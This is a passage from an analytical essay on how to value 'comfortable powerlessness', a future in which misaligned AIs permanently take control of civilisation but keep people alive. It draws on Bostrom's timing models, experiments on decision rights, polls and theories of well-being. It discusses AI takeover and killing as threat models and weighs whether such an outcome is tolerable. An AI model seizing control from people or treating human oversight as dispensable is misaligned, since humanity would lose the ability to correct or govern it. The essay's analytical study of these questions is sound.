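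Nobody has measured *p*, and it need not stay constant. It could be much higher per calendar year if history speeds up. Hanson imagines emulations that typically run a thousand times faster than people, so that a few years could contain millennia of their history, with all its wars and revolutions. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per year of the emulations' experience would then be about 1 in 100 per human year. Hanson adds that retired emulations, which would run more slowly, would share people's interest in stability and might help protect it.

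The risk could also fall almost to zero. Nesov thinks a civilisation of AIs that prevented its own values from drifting would keep whatever care for people it began with, so nearly all the danger would lie in the transition. For someone unsure which picture is right, averaging the yearly risks would understate the chance that the comfort lasts. If the yearly risk *p* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 per cent, the comfort has about a 50 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, because it almost certainly lasts in one case and almost certainly fails in the other. Using the average risk of 0.5 per cent would give a chance of less than 1 per cent.

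## Ranking the outcome by self-interest: years of life and living standards

A self-interested person who expects powerless people to stay alive and comfortable will mainly care how long and how well they would live. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares futures by the expected years of life they give people alive today. He takes the person-affecting view and averages over the whole present population, but a self-interested person can do the same calculation with their own figures.

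### Launching superintelligence now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has only two options, which are to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that rejuvenation medicine would give everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent, so people who kept it for good would live about 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). But launching also has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once. It increases life expectancy if

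(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent. Even a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 expected years, slightly more than the 40 that people would have had anyway.

The general condition allows for different death rates and for years that are better or worse than today's:

*x* < 1 − (*w*₀ × *m*₁) / (*w*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and *w*₀ and *w*₁ are weights for how good a year of life is before and after. Bostrom works out the highest tolerable risk of extinction for several cases:

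| Life expectancy after launch | Years as good as today's | Years twice as good | Years ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the bottom row, medicine adds only 20 years of life because it fails to stop ageing. Quality of life greatly affects the result in that row but has almost no effect in the top row, where length of life is enough to determine it.

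Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. An earlier forum post, *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, makes a similar case with a 55-year-old who can have superintelligence now, with a 50 per cent chance of extinction, or in 70 years, with a 1 per cent chance. Someone who cares about nobody else might do better to launch now, for an even chance of living for millennia, than to wait and live another 15 to 50 years of ordinary life.

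### Why misaligned AI need not count as a failure

Only deaths count as failures in this model. Bostrom points out that his limit applies to the chance that AI causes human extinction. The tolerable chance that superintelligence is misaligned could be higher, plausibly as high as 100 per cent, because misaligned AI might well not kill everyone.

Suppose that misalignment is certain. The chance of extinction is then the chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone, and launching increases life expectancy if that chance is below 97 per cent. Greenblatt estimated the chance of extinction after a misaligned takeover at about 25 per cent. The model has no separate category for comfortable powerlessness and counts it as a complete success, so an AI that permanently took control of civilisation but kept people healthy for 1,400 years would score as well as one that left them in charge.

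The figure of 100 per cent also depends on the assumption that misaligned AIs would share their medicine. If the survivors lived only their ordinary 40 years, launching an AI that was certain to be misaligned could never increase life expectancy, because it would add a risk of death but no extra years.

### Giving comfortable powerlessness its own value

The model can be extended to three outcomes. This extension is an illustration and not Bostrom's own. Let *e* be the probability of extinction and *d* the probability of comfortable powerlessness, so that flourishing has the remaining probability, 1 − *e* − *d*. The value weight *q* measures how good a comfortable powerless life is for the person living it, on a scale where death now is 0 and a life in a flourishing future is 1. If a year today is as good as a year in a flourishing future, an ordinary life without superintelligence is worth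 40/1,400, or about 0.029. Launching is then better than never launching if

(1 − *e* − *d*) + *d* × *q* > 40/1,400

If *e* = 20 per cent, *d* = 78 per cent and flourishing = 2 per cent, which are close to the probabilities Nesov suggested, the condition becomes 0.02 + 0.78*q* > 0.0286. Launching is then better if *q* is above about 0.011.

The threshold is this low because a 2 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth 28 expected years. For someone with 40 years left, comfortable powerlessness has to supply the other 12, and since it has a 78 per cent chance of happening, it needs to be worth only about 15 years of present-day life. Anyone with fewer than 28 years left would gain from a launch even if comfortable powerlessness were no better than death. The threshold for someone with 40 years left would still be only 0.036 if there were no chance of flourishing and *d* rose to 80 per cent.

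A self-interested person should set *e* to their own chance of dying in the transition, which is higher than the chance that everyone dies. Greenblatt expected a misaligned takeover to kill around half of humanity on average. Raising *e* to 50 per cent and cutting *d* to 48 per cent moves the threshold to 0.018.

The comfort does not have to last 1,400 years either. If powerless people had a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything, on top of their small risk of dying, they would have about 93 comfortable years on average. If those years were as good as today's, *q* would be about 0.07, six times the original threshold. This assumes that losing everything is no worse than dying, which may be too optimistic.

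### How much distant years are worth

All these results count the thousandth year of a life as worth as much as the next one. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. In his later models, the value of a life grows more slowly than its length *T*, in proportion to

*T*^(1 − γ)

A higher γ makes extra years lose value faster. Bostrom takes 0.26 as a typical figure from health economics. At that value, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. The tolerable risk of extinction falls from 97 to 93 per cent, and the threshold for *q* in the worked case rises to 0.067. With γ at 0.35, the highest value he uses, the threshold is about 0.10. These estimates of γ come from research on lives of ordinary length, so it is uncertain whether they would hold for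 lives of many centuries.

A more extreme view is that living much beyond about seventy years adds almost nothing to the value of a life. Someone who held this view would gain little from life extension, so launching would have to make up for its risks by improving the quality of their years. In the worked case, if flourishing made life twice as good as it is now, comfortable powerlessness would still have to be about 23 per cent better than life today for launching to be worth its risks.

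Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness, loneliness and lost abilities that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living. But only months were at stake, so it gives little guidance on what they would risk for another thousand years.

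Discounting the future makes far more difference than a typical value of γ. Some people have a pure time preference, which means that they care less about a good year simply because it comes later. Bostrom's middle case is a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. At that rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 expected years only about 33. The table applies his figures to the simple model and to the worked case:

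| Assumptions | Highest tolerable risk of extinction if all survivors flourish | Value of *q* needed in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 0.011 |
| Extra years lose value (γ = 0.26) | 93% | 0.067 |
| 1.5% discount rate | 61% | 0.48 |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 0.69 |
| 3% discount rate, flourishing years twice as good as today's | 72% | 0.33 |
| 3% discount rate, flourishing years twice as good, γ = 0.26 | 61% | 0.47 |

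In the fourth and fifth rows, a powerless year has to be about two-thirds as good as a year today. A high standard of living would easily meet that condition, unless having no say took away a large part of what makes life good.

Discounting also answers an objection to the figure of 1,400 years. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that Bostrom could as well have chosen a million or a billion years, which would favour an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom replied that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate a point, and that even a billion years would not have this effect in his fuller models. At a 3 per cent discount rate, an endless life is worth 33.3 undiscounted years and a life of 1,400 years is worth 32.6, so replacing the second with the first raises the tolerable risk by about one percentage point.

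The choice of discount rate can therefore decide whether a pessimist should launch. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. Someone who shared that estimate and counted all years equally would gain from launching. With a 3 per cent discount rate, they would gain only if life after a launch was better than life today as well as longer, even if they did not mind being powerless.

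It is not obvious that a self-interested person should discount at 3 per cent. The model already includes the risk of dying before the later years arrive, so the discount reflects only impatience. A 30-year-old who applied it would value a year of life at 80 less than a quarter as much as this year, even if both were certain and equally enjoyable. People who would regret that attitude at 80 have a reason to use a lower rate.

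### Whether the extra years would reach everyone

Comfortable powerlessness includes long lives by definition, but nobody can be sure in advance of getting one. A commenter in the forum discussion suggested that only billionaires, about 3,000 people, might live for 1,400 years. This would raise average life expectancy worldwide by less than five hours, so almost no risk of extinction would be worth taking for the average person. The paper mostly leaves aside who would get the benefits. Elsewhere in the discussion, Bostrom acknowledged that it would be hard for longevity treatments to make a global difference if they were expensive.

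Whether launching benefits one person depends on how likely they are to get the treatment. Suppose survivors who miss out live their ordinary 40 years, and powerless years are as good as today's. In the worked case, launching then increases a person's expected years if their chance of treatment is above 0.7 per cent. If powerless years are only half as good, the chance must be above 4 per cent. For someone who counts all years equally, access would have to be extremely restricted for launching to leave them worse off, and Nesov expects superintelligent AIs to make medicine almost free. But a discount rate of 3 per cent raises the required chance to about 32 per cent, even if powerless years are as good as today's, and unequal access then becomes a serious objection.

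Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Several readers objected that Bostrom treats this as a special scenario and never estimates how likely it is. One suggested cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later, and noted that Bostrom's reasoning would also support it. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. He thought existing cryonics methods had a decent chance of preserving people successfully, but that cryonics faced formidable social obstacles and that technical progress in longevity medicine had been slow.

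The omission matters more than these replies suggest. If there were a 10 per cent chance of reaching the same 1,400-year life expectancy without superintelligence, never launching would give 176 expected years of life instead of 40. The *q* needed in the worked case would rise from 0.011 to about 0.14, even with no discounting.

### Killing 97 per cent of people to give 3 per cent very long lives

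In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk *x* to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader found it disturbing that this gives a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same value as the certain death of 97 per cent of people in exchange for very long lives for the other 3 per cent. The reader thought almost everyone would find the second option horrible. The first should seem even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

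Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy increases even at risks of up to 97 per cent, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out the diminishing value of extra years and how fairly the outcome is distributed. He added that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same. A lottery would also give everyone equal chances but very unequal results, which matters to people who care about equality of outcomes.

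The reader answered that the later models have the same problem with less extreme numbers. For example, if the risk of extinction starts at 50 per cent and safety research reduces it by 5 per cent of its current level each year, people alive today maximise their life expectancy by launching when the risk is still 32 per cent. In the model, this is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

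If extra years lose value at Bostrom's typical rate, a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth less than half of an ordinary remaining life, so a self-interested person would refuse the original deal. But they would still accept a deal that killed 90 per cent of people. In the worked case, the equivalent deal kills 20 per cent of people, leaves 78 per cent comfortable but powerless, and gives 2 per cent a flourishing life.

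The objection does not change how a purely self-interested person ranks the outcomes. Someone who can't tell whether they will be among the survivors has the same chance of surviving under either deal, and by definition does not care what happens to anyone else. But the objection is a strong reason not to let a self-interested ranking decide what happens to everybody.

Few people are purely self-interested. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that people who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own death by having children, but cannot make up for extinction this way. For them, extinction is worse than their own death alone, so an analysis that treats the two as equal will overstate the risk they should accept. Bostrom says in the discussion that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that he studies it because it may be one part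 of a more plausible position.

Bostrom's critics worry about how people will use his analysis. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush towards superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Selfish reasoning by the people who control AI could also undermine safety work. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. Spreading safety techniques might then not reduce the overall danger, because a developer who had judged a launch too risky might go ahead once they made it somewhat safer.

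### The order for a purely self-interested person

If all years count equally, a purely self-interested person should rank flourishing first, comfortable powerlessness second, an ordinary life without superintelligence third and extinction last. Comfortable powerlessness ranks above an ordinary life as long as a powerless year is worth more than a thirty-fifth of a year today. At a 3 per cent discount rate, a powerless year has to be worth at least 56 per cent of a year today. For someone who thinks seventy years is a full life, it has to be better than a year today.

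These conditions apply to a choice between two certain outcomes. Launching superintelligence might end in death, so a person could rank comfortable powerlessness above their present life and still refuse to launch. In the worked case, a person with a 3 per cent discount rate who valued a powerless year at 60 per cent of a year today would both rank the outcomes this way and refuse to launch, if flourishing years were no better than today's.

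A fate worse than death could overturn the case for launching even for someone who does not discount. One commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that if powerful people aligned AI to themselves, they might keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. Another replied that servitude would have no economic purpose once machines were better than people at everything. The first answered that powerful people would still have a motive, because they also want to feel socially dominant.

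In the worked case, suppose that *q* is 0.5 and that 1 percentage point of the 78 per cent goes to a future of this kind. Launching would still be the better choice unless that fate were about 38 times as bad as a flourishing life is good. If its probability were 10 per cent, being 3.3 times as bad would be enough to make launching the worse choice. *Possible Divergence* suggests that selfish people might believe they could recognise such a future as it emerged and kill themselves in time. If they could, it would be no worse for them than extinction, so the calculation could include its probability in *e*. But people with no power over AIs that controlled their surroundings and medical care might have no way to escape.

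## Deciding how much to deduct for having no say

If a comfortable powerless life and a life in a flourishing future are equally long and well supplied, the value weight *q* is 1 minus the deduction for having no say. That deduction should contain only what a say is worth to the person who has it, apart from any security or comfort it protects. This excludes many of the things people fear about advanced AI. If AI does nearly all the work in a flourishing future too, people lose their careers in both futures, so the loss cancels out. The deduction should also leave out the danger that AIs will one day take people's comforts away, because the estimate of how long the comfort lasts already covers that danger.

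### Which kinds of influence people would lose

People can influence their own lives, their society and the far future. Comfortable powerlessness rules out any real influence over the far future, but it could leave people much of their influence over their own lives and society.

AIs that ran civilisation might let people make their own personal choices, or might make those choices for them, as guardians would. If people kept these choices, they might have more personal freedom than they do now, because they would no longer have to work for a living. People make such choices every day, so losing them would call for a much larger deduction than losing a vote.

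A single vote rarely decides a national election, but people also affect their society by striking, campaigning or standing for the local council. Much of this could survive on a small scale, with people still running schools, churches and towns, as long as nothing they decided there changed the course of civilisation.

Most people would lose almost no individual influence over the far future, because they have almost none now. If everyone alive today had an equal share in deciding it, each share would be about one part in 8 billion, and a flourishing future would not necessarily give anyone more. Each campaigner against slavery also had very little influence, but together they succeeded, and those who died too early to see it could hope that others would finish the work. In a permanently powerless world, no human movement could change the direction of civilisation, however many people joined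 it and however long they tried. This would be an important loss for someone who finds much of their purpose in such movements, but a very small one for someone who never thinks about politics. Heads of government and leading scientists would lose more than either, so *q* need not be the same for everyone.

### What theories of well-being imply

How much these losses matter to a self-interested person depends on what makes a life go well. According to hedonism, a life is good only to the extent that it feels good. A hedonist would deduct something for humiliation, boredom or anxiety about what the AIs might do next, but nothing for powerlessness that people never feel. If AIs governed better than people and so made daily life more pleasant, the hedonist would have to add that improvement to *q*. The deduction is therefore small and might even be negative.

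Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. On these theories, someone who wants humanity to govern itself is worse off under AI rule even if every day is pleasant, and the size of the deduction depends on how much they want it. But not every desire seems to affect how well the life of the person who has it goes. Derek Parfit gave the example of meeting a sick stranger, hoping that they recover, and never hearing of them again. The stranger's recovery hardly makes one's own life better. A vague hope that humanity will still be in charge in a million years looks similar, so a self-interested person could leave it out of the deduction. That is harder for someone who has spent decades working for self-government, because the cause has become a large part of their life.

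Other theories list several things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy. Achievement would partly survive. Chess players still care about winning, even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and people could still learn the violin or bring up children well. They could no longer found a state or reform the law in a way that shaped what came later. Autonomy, meaning running one's own life, might survive fully or disappear almost completely, depending on whether the AIs acted as guardians.

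Someone unsure which theory is right can average the deductions, weighting each by the chance that its theory is right. Suppose a person gives hedonism a 50 per cent chance and deducts 2 per cent on that theory. They give desire theories a 30 per cent chance and deduct 20 per cent, and they give a 20 per cent chance to a list that includes achievement and autonomy, on which they deduct 40 per cent. The average deduction is 15 per cent (0.01 + 0.06 + 0.08), so *q* is 0.85. Even a person who leans towards hedonism can therefore end up with a noticeable deduction. This method assumes that a given percentage means the same on each theory, which philosophers dispute.

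### Living under a kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object to AI rule even if the AIs never interfere with anyone. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that freedom is non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in one's choices. On this account, a slave with a kindly master has a more pleasant life but is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time without having to answer to him. If freedom were only the absence of interference, as many people think, the slave would be free for as long as his master let him do as he pleased.

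Comfortable powerlessness closely resembles this example. The AIs would treat people well, but people could do nothing if the AIs stopped. Bales counts power as domination only when AIs actively exercise it, but Pettit counts it even if nobody ever uses it.

Developers might try to avoid the problem by building AIs that cannot act against people's interests. Whether that would work depends on which version of Pettit's theory one accepts. In 1997, he objected to power that can be used without having to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. AIs whose design forced them to take account of these might not dominate anyone in that sense. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he holds that interference avoids domination only if the people affected control it themselves, which people who have permanently lost their influence cannot do.

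Anyone who accepts Pettit's account still has to decide how much worse domination makes a life, because a person can be unfree without being badly off. In Pettit's description, a slave suffers from never knowing when the master will interfere, having to flatter him and guess his wishes, and living with everyone knowing that he is the master's inferior. Reliable AIs would remove most of the uncertainty, and people would have no reason to flatter them if it had no effect, but people would still have inferior status.

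Many people already live under governments they cannot remove, and most of them think their lives are worth living. Most residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, many of whom chose to move there for better pay despite having little prospect of ever voting. Their choice suggests that a higher standard of living can make up for a large loss of political influence. But these migrants can leave if they are unhappy, which would be impossible if AIs ran the whole world.

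### What people will pay to stay in charge

Economists have tried to measure how much people value control apart from its results. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, paired subjects in a laboratory game. Whoever held the decision right chose a project, which could suit one player better than the other, and decided how much effort to put in. More effort cost money but made success more likely. The player who started with the right could keep it or hand it to the partner, and had to state the lowest effort from the partner they would accept in order to hand it over. At that level of effort, keeping the right and handing it over were equally attractive to the player.

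Each option amounted to a gamble with known payoffs and probabilities. Later in the experiment, the same players put a cash value on both gambles, with no decision right attached to either. Players who cared only about money would have valued the two equally. On average, the players valued the gamble from giving up control about 17 per cent more than the gamble from keeping it, so in the game they had been sacrificing money to stay in charge.

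If a whole life without control also had to be 17 per cent better to be equally attractive, *q* would be about 0.85 (1 ÷ 1.17). This figure is a useful starting point but weak evidence, because the players gave up only one decision, for small sums, to another person in the same room or building, and kept control of everything else in their lives. Losing control permanently could matter far more. It could also matter less, because the decision in the game directly affected the player's own earnings, while most decisions about the course of civilisation would have no visible effect on any particular person.

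In experiments in France and Japan, *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) distinguished three motives for valuing control: independence from other people, power over them and self-reliance. Subjects in both countries valued control, but only self-reliance had a significant effect. This makes it harder to base a large deduction on Pettit's account, which would lead one to expect that people mind depending on someone else's will. It also suggests that the deduction should mainly be for losing influence over one's own life, since AIs could run civilisation and still leave people plenty to do for themselves.

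Collective decisions may work differently. In similar experiments with teams, those that agreed easily valued keeping control of a decision much less than individuals did, while those that quarrelled valued it highly. Humanity rarely agrees easily, so it may be more like the teams that quarrelled, though laboratory teams are a poor model of a whole species.

### Whether a pleasant life is enough

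The philosopher Robert Nozick used a thought experiment, the experience machine, to test whether people care about anything besides how their lives feel. The machine would give someone whatever experiences they liked for the rest of their life, and they would believe it was all real. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and took this as a sign that they want to do things, not just feel as if they are. If he was right, comfort alone could not make up for having no real effect on the world.

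Most people do refuse to plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 per cent of participants in a study by Dan Weijers opposed it in Nozick's original scenario, and 71 per cent opposed it in a shorter version by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. Part of the reluctance may concern the machine itself, since *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) found people more willing to accept less invasive alternatives, such as a pill that produces the experiences.

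Attachment to the life they already have may also explain why people refuse to enter the machine. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question by telling students they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. Each version of the story went to 24 students. Only 3 chose to leave when told that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, compared with about half when told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people valued reality as much as Nozick thought, far more of the second group would have chosen to leave. De Brigard concludes that people tend to prefer whatever life they are used to. The groups were too small to measure how strong this tendency is.

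Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither life is more familiar to him. Subjects had to choose what was best for Boris himself. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5 per cent of 82 subjects chose the machine, compared with about 16 per cent of the 79 who answered Nozick's version for themselves. Correcting for familiarity accounted for only about 12 percentage points of the difference, choosing for a stranger for another 12, and removing distracting details for about 16.

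People may also have good reasons to prefer a familiar life. *Experience machine experiments* discusses the philosopher Basil Smith's suggestion that people refuse the machine to keep their existing relationships, which would be sensible and not a bias. But powerless people would keep their relationships, and their friends, children and gardens would be real, so the machine takes away much more than AI rule would. If about half of subjects think even the machine is best for Boris, it is hard to defend a very large deduction with the thought experiment.

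The studies count how many people refuse the machine but don't measure how bad those people think it is. Someone who only slightly prefers reality gives the same answer as someone who would rather die than plug in. Someone who plugs in also leaves behind a world that other people still run, so the studies don't test how people would feel if humanity as a whole had lost control.

### What polls find about AI rule

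Pollsters have asked about political power more directly. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a survey of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39, which the pollster ran in October and November 2025 with the Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group. Forty-one per cent supported taking power away from most lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control most public policy, while 49 per cent were opposed. Thirty-six per cent favoured letting AI determine people's rights, including rights to speech, religion and property. According to The Washington Times (2025), the public policy question began "If AI continues to improve", which may have led people to imagine an unusually capable government.

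Support of this size extends beyond young Americans. In a survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 36.6 per cent thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Respondents also strongly preferred AI that helps people understand the issues and make their own choices. Many may therefore think poorly of politicians but still want to keep their own say.

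Americans are much warier when they consider particular decisions about people's lives:

| Poll | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov (2026) | 1,099 US adult citizens, March–April 2026 | 23% trust AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions; 64% trust it not much or not at all |
| Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* | 5,154 US adults, July–August 2026 | Fewer than 10% would let AI make the final call on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority; 45–54% want no AI in these decisions at all |

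Using AI more does not seem to have removed this reluctance. In the Rutgers survey, 72 per cent of adults had used a major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in late 2024. Among daily users, 48 per cent said they were worried about AI.

Some people might object to AI decisions only because they expect mistakes. That objection should not lower *q*, which assumes that the comfort is real. A poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) comes closer to isolating the value of human involvement. Most of the Americans polled would want a human to help read medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, attributes this to a lack of trust. Some respondents may have doubted that the AI would be more accurate. Others may have wanted a person involved for its own sake, and only that preference is a reason to lower *q*.

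All these polls are about arrangements that people could later reverse, and they compare AI with today's politicians and officials. Comfortable powerlessness is permanent, and *q* compares it with a flourishing future, in which people might govern themselves much better than now. Still, the polls show that a large minority does not regard losing political power to AI as an obvious loss, so for some people the deduction for influence over society may be close to zero.

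### What people who build AI prefer

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects AI, hopefully benevolent, to rule humanity permanently. The employee would have preferred something else, but called this "still much better than what I actually fear most", which was that everyone might die. This ranking implies only that *q* is between 0 and 1. It also comes from one anonymous person, although Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found that many people there regard such a handover as one of the better outcomes.

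The blogger Scott Alexander is one defender of the handover. In a passage that Teslo quotes, he would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, once people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. On a desire theory, people who wanted this would lose little or nothing by getting it, and might even put *q* above 1. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean afterwards and when most of humanity would have agreed. These are good objections to a few people choosing for everyone, but they bear less on how good life would be for someone who was glad of the result.

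OpenAI's public position is very different. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for preserving individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its own future. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control. They also want every leading laboratory to make the same commitment, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

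Altman and Brockman's position is poor evidence about how much a say is worth to one person, because they are writing about humanity's interests, and losing control could lead to much worse than comfortable powerlessness. Read as a self-interested ranking, their position would imply a surprisingly low *q*. A person who preferred never building superintelligence to certain comfortable powerlessness would have to put *q* below about 0.03 if all years count equally, or below about 0.56 at a discount rate of 3 per cent.

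Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also mix the two concerns in a post quoted by The Decoder, where they write that automating everything would be both unfulfilling and dangerous. Only the lack of fulfilment belongs in *q*. The danger affects how likely people are to stay alive and comfortable, so counting it in *q* too would make the outcome look worse than it is. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in convincing the public that it will keep people in charge, just as employees who expect to lose control have a motive to believe that losing it would be tolerable.

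### Whether people would get used to it

Many people would probably adapt to having no say, as they do to much else that they expect to find unbearable. Students in de Brigard's study often said they would stay in their current life if they learned it was artificial. Children born after the loss of power would have no other life to compare theirs with. Because people tend to prefer a familiar life, people today may overestimate how bad powerlessness would be, and those who later live with it may underestimate what they are missing.

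The more someone alive today discounts the future, the less they gain from eventually adapting to powerlessness. Suppose that powerlessness halves the value of life for the first 20 years and makes no difference after that. If all years count equally and life expectancy is 1,400 years, those 20 years make up about 1.4 per cent of the expected total, so *q* is about 0.99. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, they make up about 46 per cent of the discounted total, and *q* falls to about 0.77.

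A hedonist would count all of the resulting contentment. Critics of simple desire theories, such as the economist Amartya Sen, point out that people in hopeless conditions often learn to want very little, and that satisfying those few wants does not show that they are doing well. The same could be true of people who stopped wanting a say because they knew they could never have one.

However, it would be wrong to dismiss all contentment of this kind. People also give up ambitions as they grow older, and many are right to be happier for it. Two reasonable tests are whether powerless people would still approve of their change of mind if they knew what had caused it, and whether they would turn down power if someone offered it back. Contentment that passed both tests should count in full. Contentment that AIs had produced through drugs or constant persuasion should count for much less, and people's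 own reports of happiness would then be poor evidence. Powerless people might have no independent way to find out which kind they had.

### A low, a middle and a high value

Nobody can read *q* off the evidence, but it is possible to make the assumptions explicit by deducting separately for each kind of influence. These figures are judgements, in percentage points of the value of a flourishing life:

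| Value of *q* | Own life | Society | Far future | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: 0.95 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Experience is nearly all that counts. AIs leave personal choices alone, people adapt quickly, and their contentment counts in full |
| Middle: 0.75 | 5 | 15 | 5 | Desires and achievement count as well as experience. AIs leave most personal choices alone but could interfere at any time, and people adapt only partly |
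| Low: 0.30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | AI guardians make many personal choices. Autonomy and freedom from domination count heavily, and contentment under such guardians counts for little |

The middle deduction is 25 points. The decision-rights experiment would suggest roughly 15, but this loss is permanent and covers far more than one choice. The deduction is not larger because people who move to countries where they can't vote, and the many poll respondents who would accept government by AI, seem to find political influence replaceable.

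A value of zero or less is also coherent for someone who would rather die than live under any master, however kind. Few people who live without political power today choose death, so this value should not be the default, but it cannot be ruled out for someone who holds the view after careful thought.

If all years count equally, even the low value is far above the 0.011 that would justify a launch in the worked case. If future years are discounted at 3 per cent and flourishing years are no better than today's, a launch requires at least 0.69. The middle value barely meets this, and the low value falls short. Influence over one's own life accounts for 35 of the 45 points between the low and middle values. A self-interested person would therefore learn more by finding out whether the AIs would leave personal choices alone than by settling what a share in humanity's distant future is worth.

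## Ranking the outcome impartially

The value weight *q* covers only the life of the person who sets it. For an impartial evaluator, the ranking depends almost entirely on what the AIs do with the cosmic endowment.

### What people keep and what the AIs make of the rest

Let *s* be the share of the cosmic endowment that people keep, and *a* the value per unit of what the AIs make of the rest. An empty universe has a value of 0, and a flourishing, human-led future has a value of 1. If value grows in proportion to resources, comfortable powerlessness is worth

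*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*

Human extinction caused by the same AIs is worth *a*, because the AIs then have everything. Extinction that leaves no successors, such as from an asteroid impact, is worth 0.

Suppose that people keep one galaxy out of the 4 billion or so that Nesov thinks are within reach, so that *s* is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. That would be lavish for them, and the AIs would hardly miss it. The formula then gives these values:

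| Value of *a* | Comfortable powerlessness | Extinction by the same AIs | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000000025 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.500000000125 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.19999999995 | 1.2 | 1 |

If *a* is below 1, comfortable powerlessness is very slightly better than extinction by the same AIs and much worse than flourishing. If *a* is 1, all three tie. If *a* is above 1, the order reverses, and the galaxy that people keep is a tiny waste of resources that the AIs would have used better.

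Unless *a* is exactly 1, comfortable powerlessness lies a fraction *s* of the way from extinction by the same AIs to flourishing. The impartial counterpart of *q* is therefore *s*, which is one part in 4 billion, whereas the middle value for *q* was 0.75. An evaluator who thought *a* was below 1 would give up guaranteed comfortable powerlessness for any chance of flourishing better than 1 in 4 billion, even if losing the gamble meant that the AIs killed everyone. If people kept a tenth of the endowment, the chance would have to be better than 1 in 10.

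If *a* is 0.5, comfortable powerlessness is about halfway in value between flourishing and extinction that leaves no successors. An impartial evaluator could therefore consider it much better than extinction by asteroid impact but hardly better than extinction by AI.

The formula assumes that the AIs would use the rest of the universe equally well whether or not they spared people. But AIs that kept people alive would probably care a little more about other beings too. If this raised *a* by a millionth, the difference would matter 4,000 times as much as the human galaxy. Human survival would then be good news mainly as evidence about the AIs. Greenblatt takes a similar view in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks people should act much the same now whether they put the chance of extinction after a misaligned takeover at 10 or 90 per cent, because the AIs would probably make much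 worse use of the cosmic endowment either way.

### Astronomical waste

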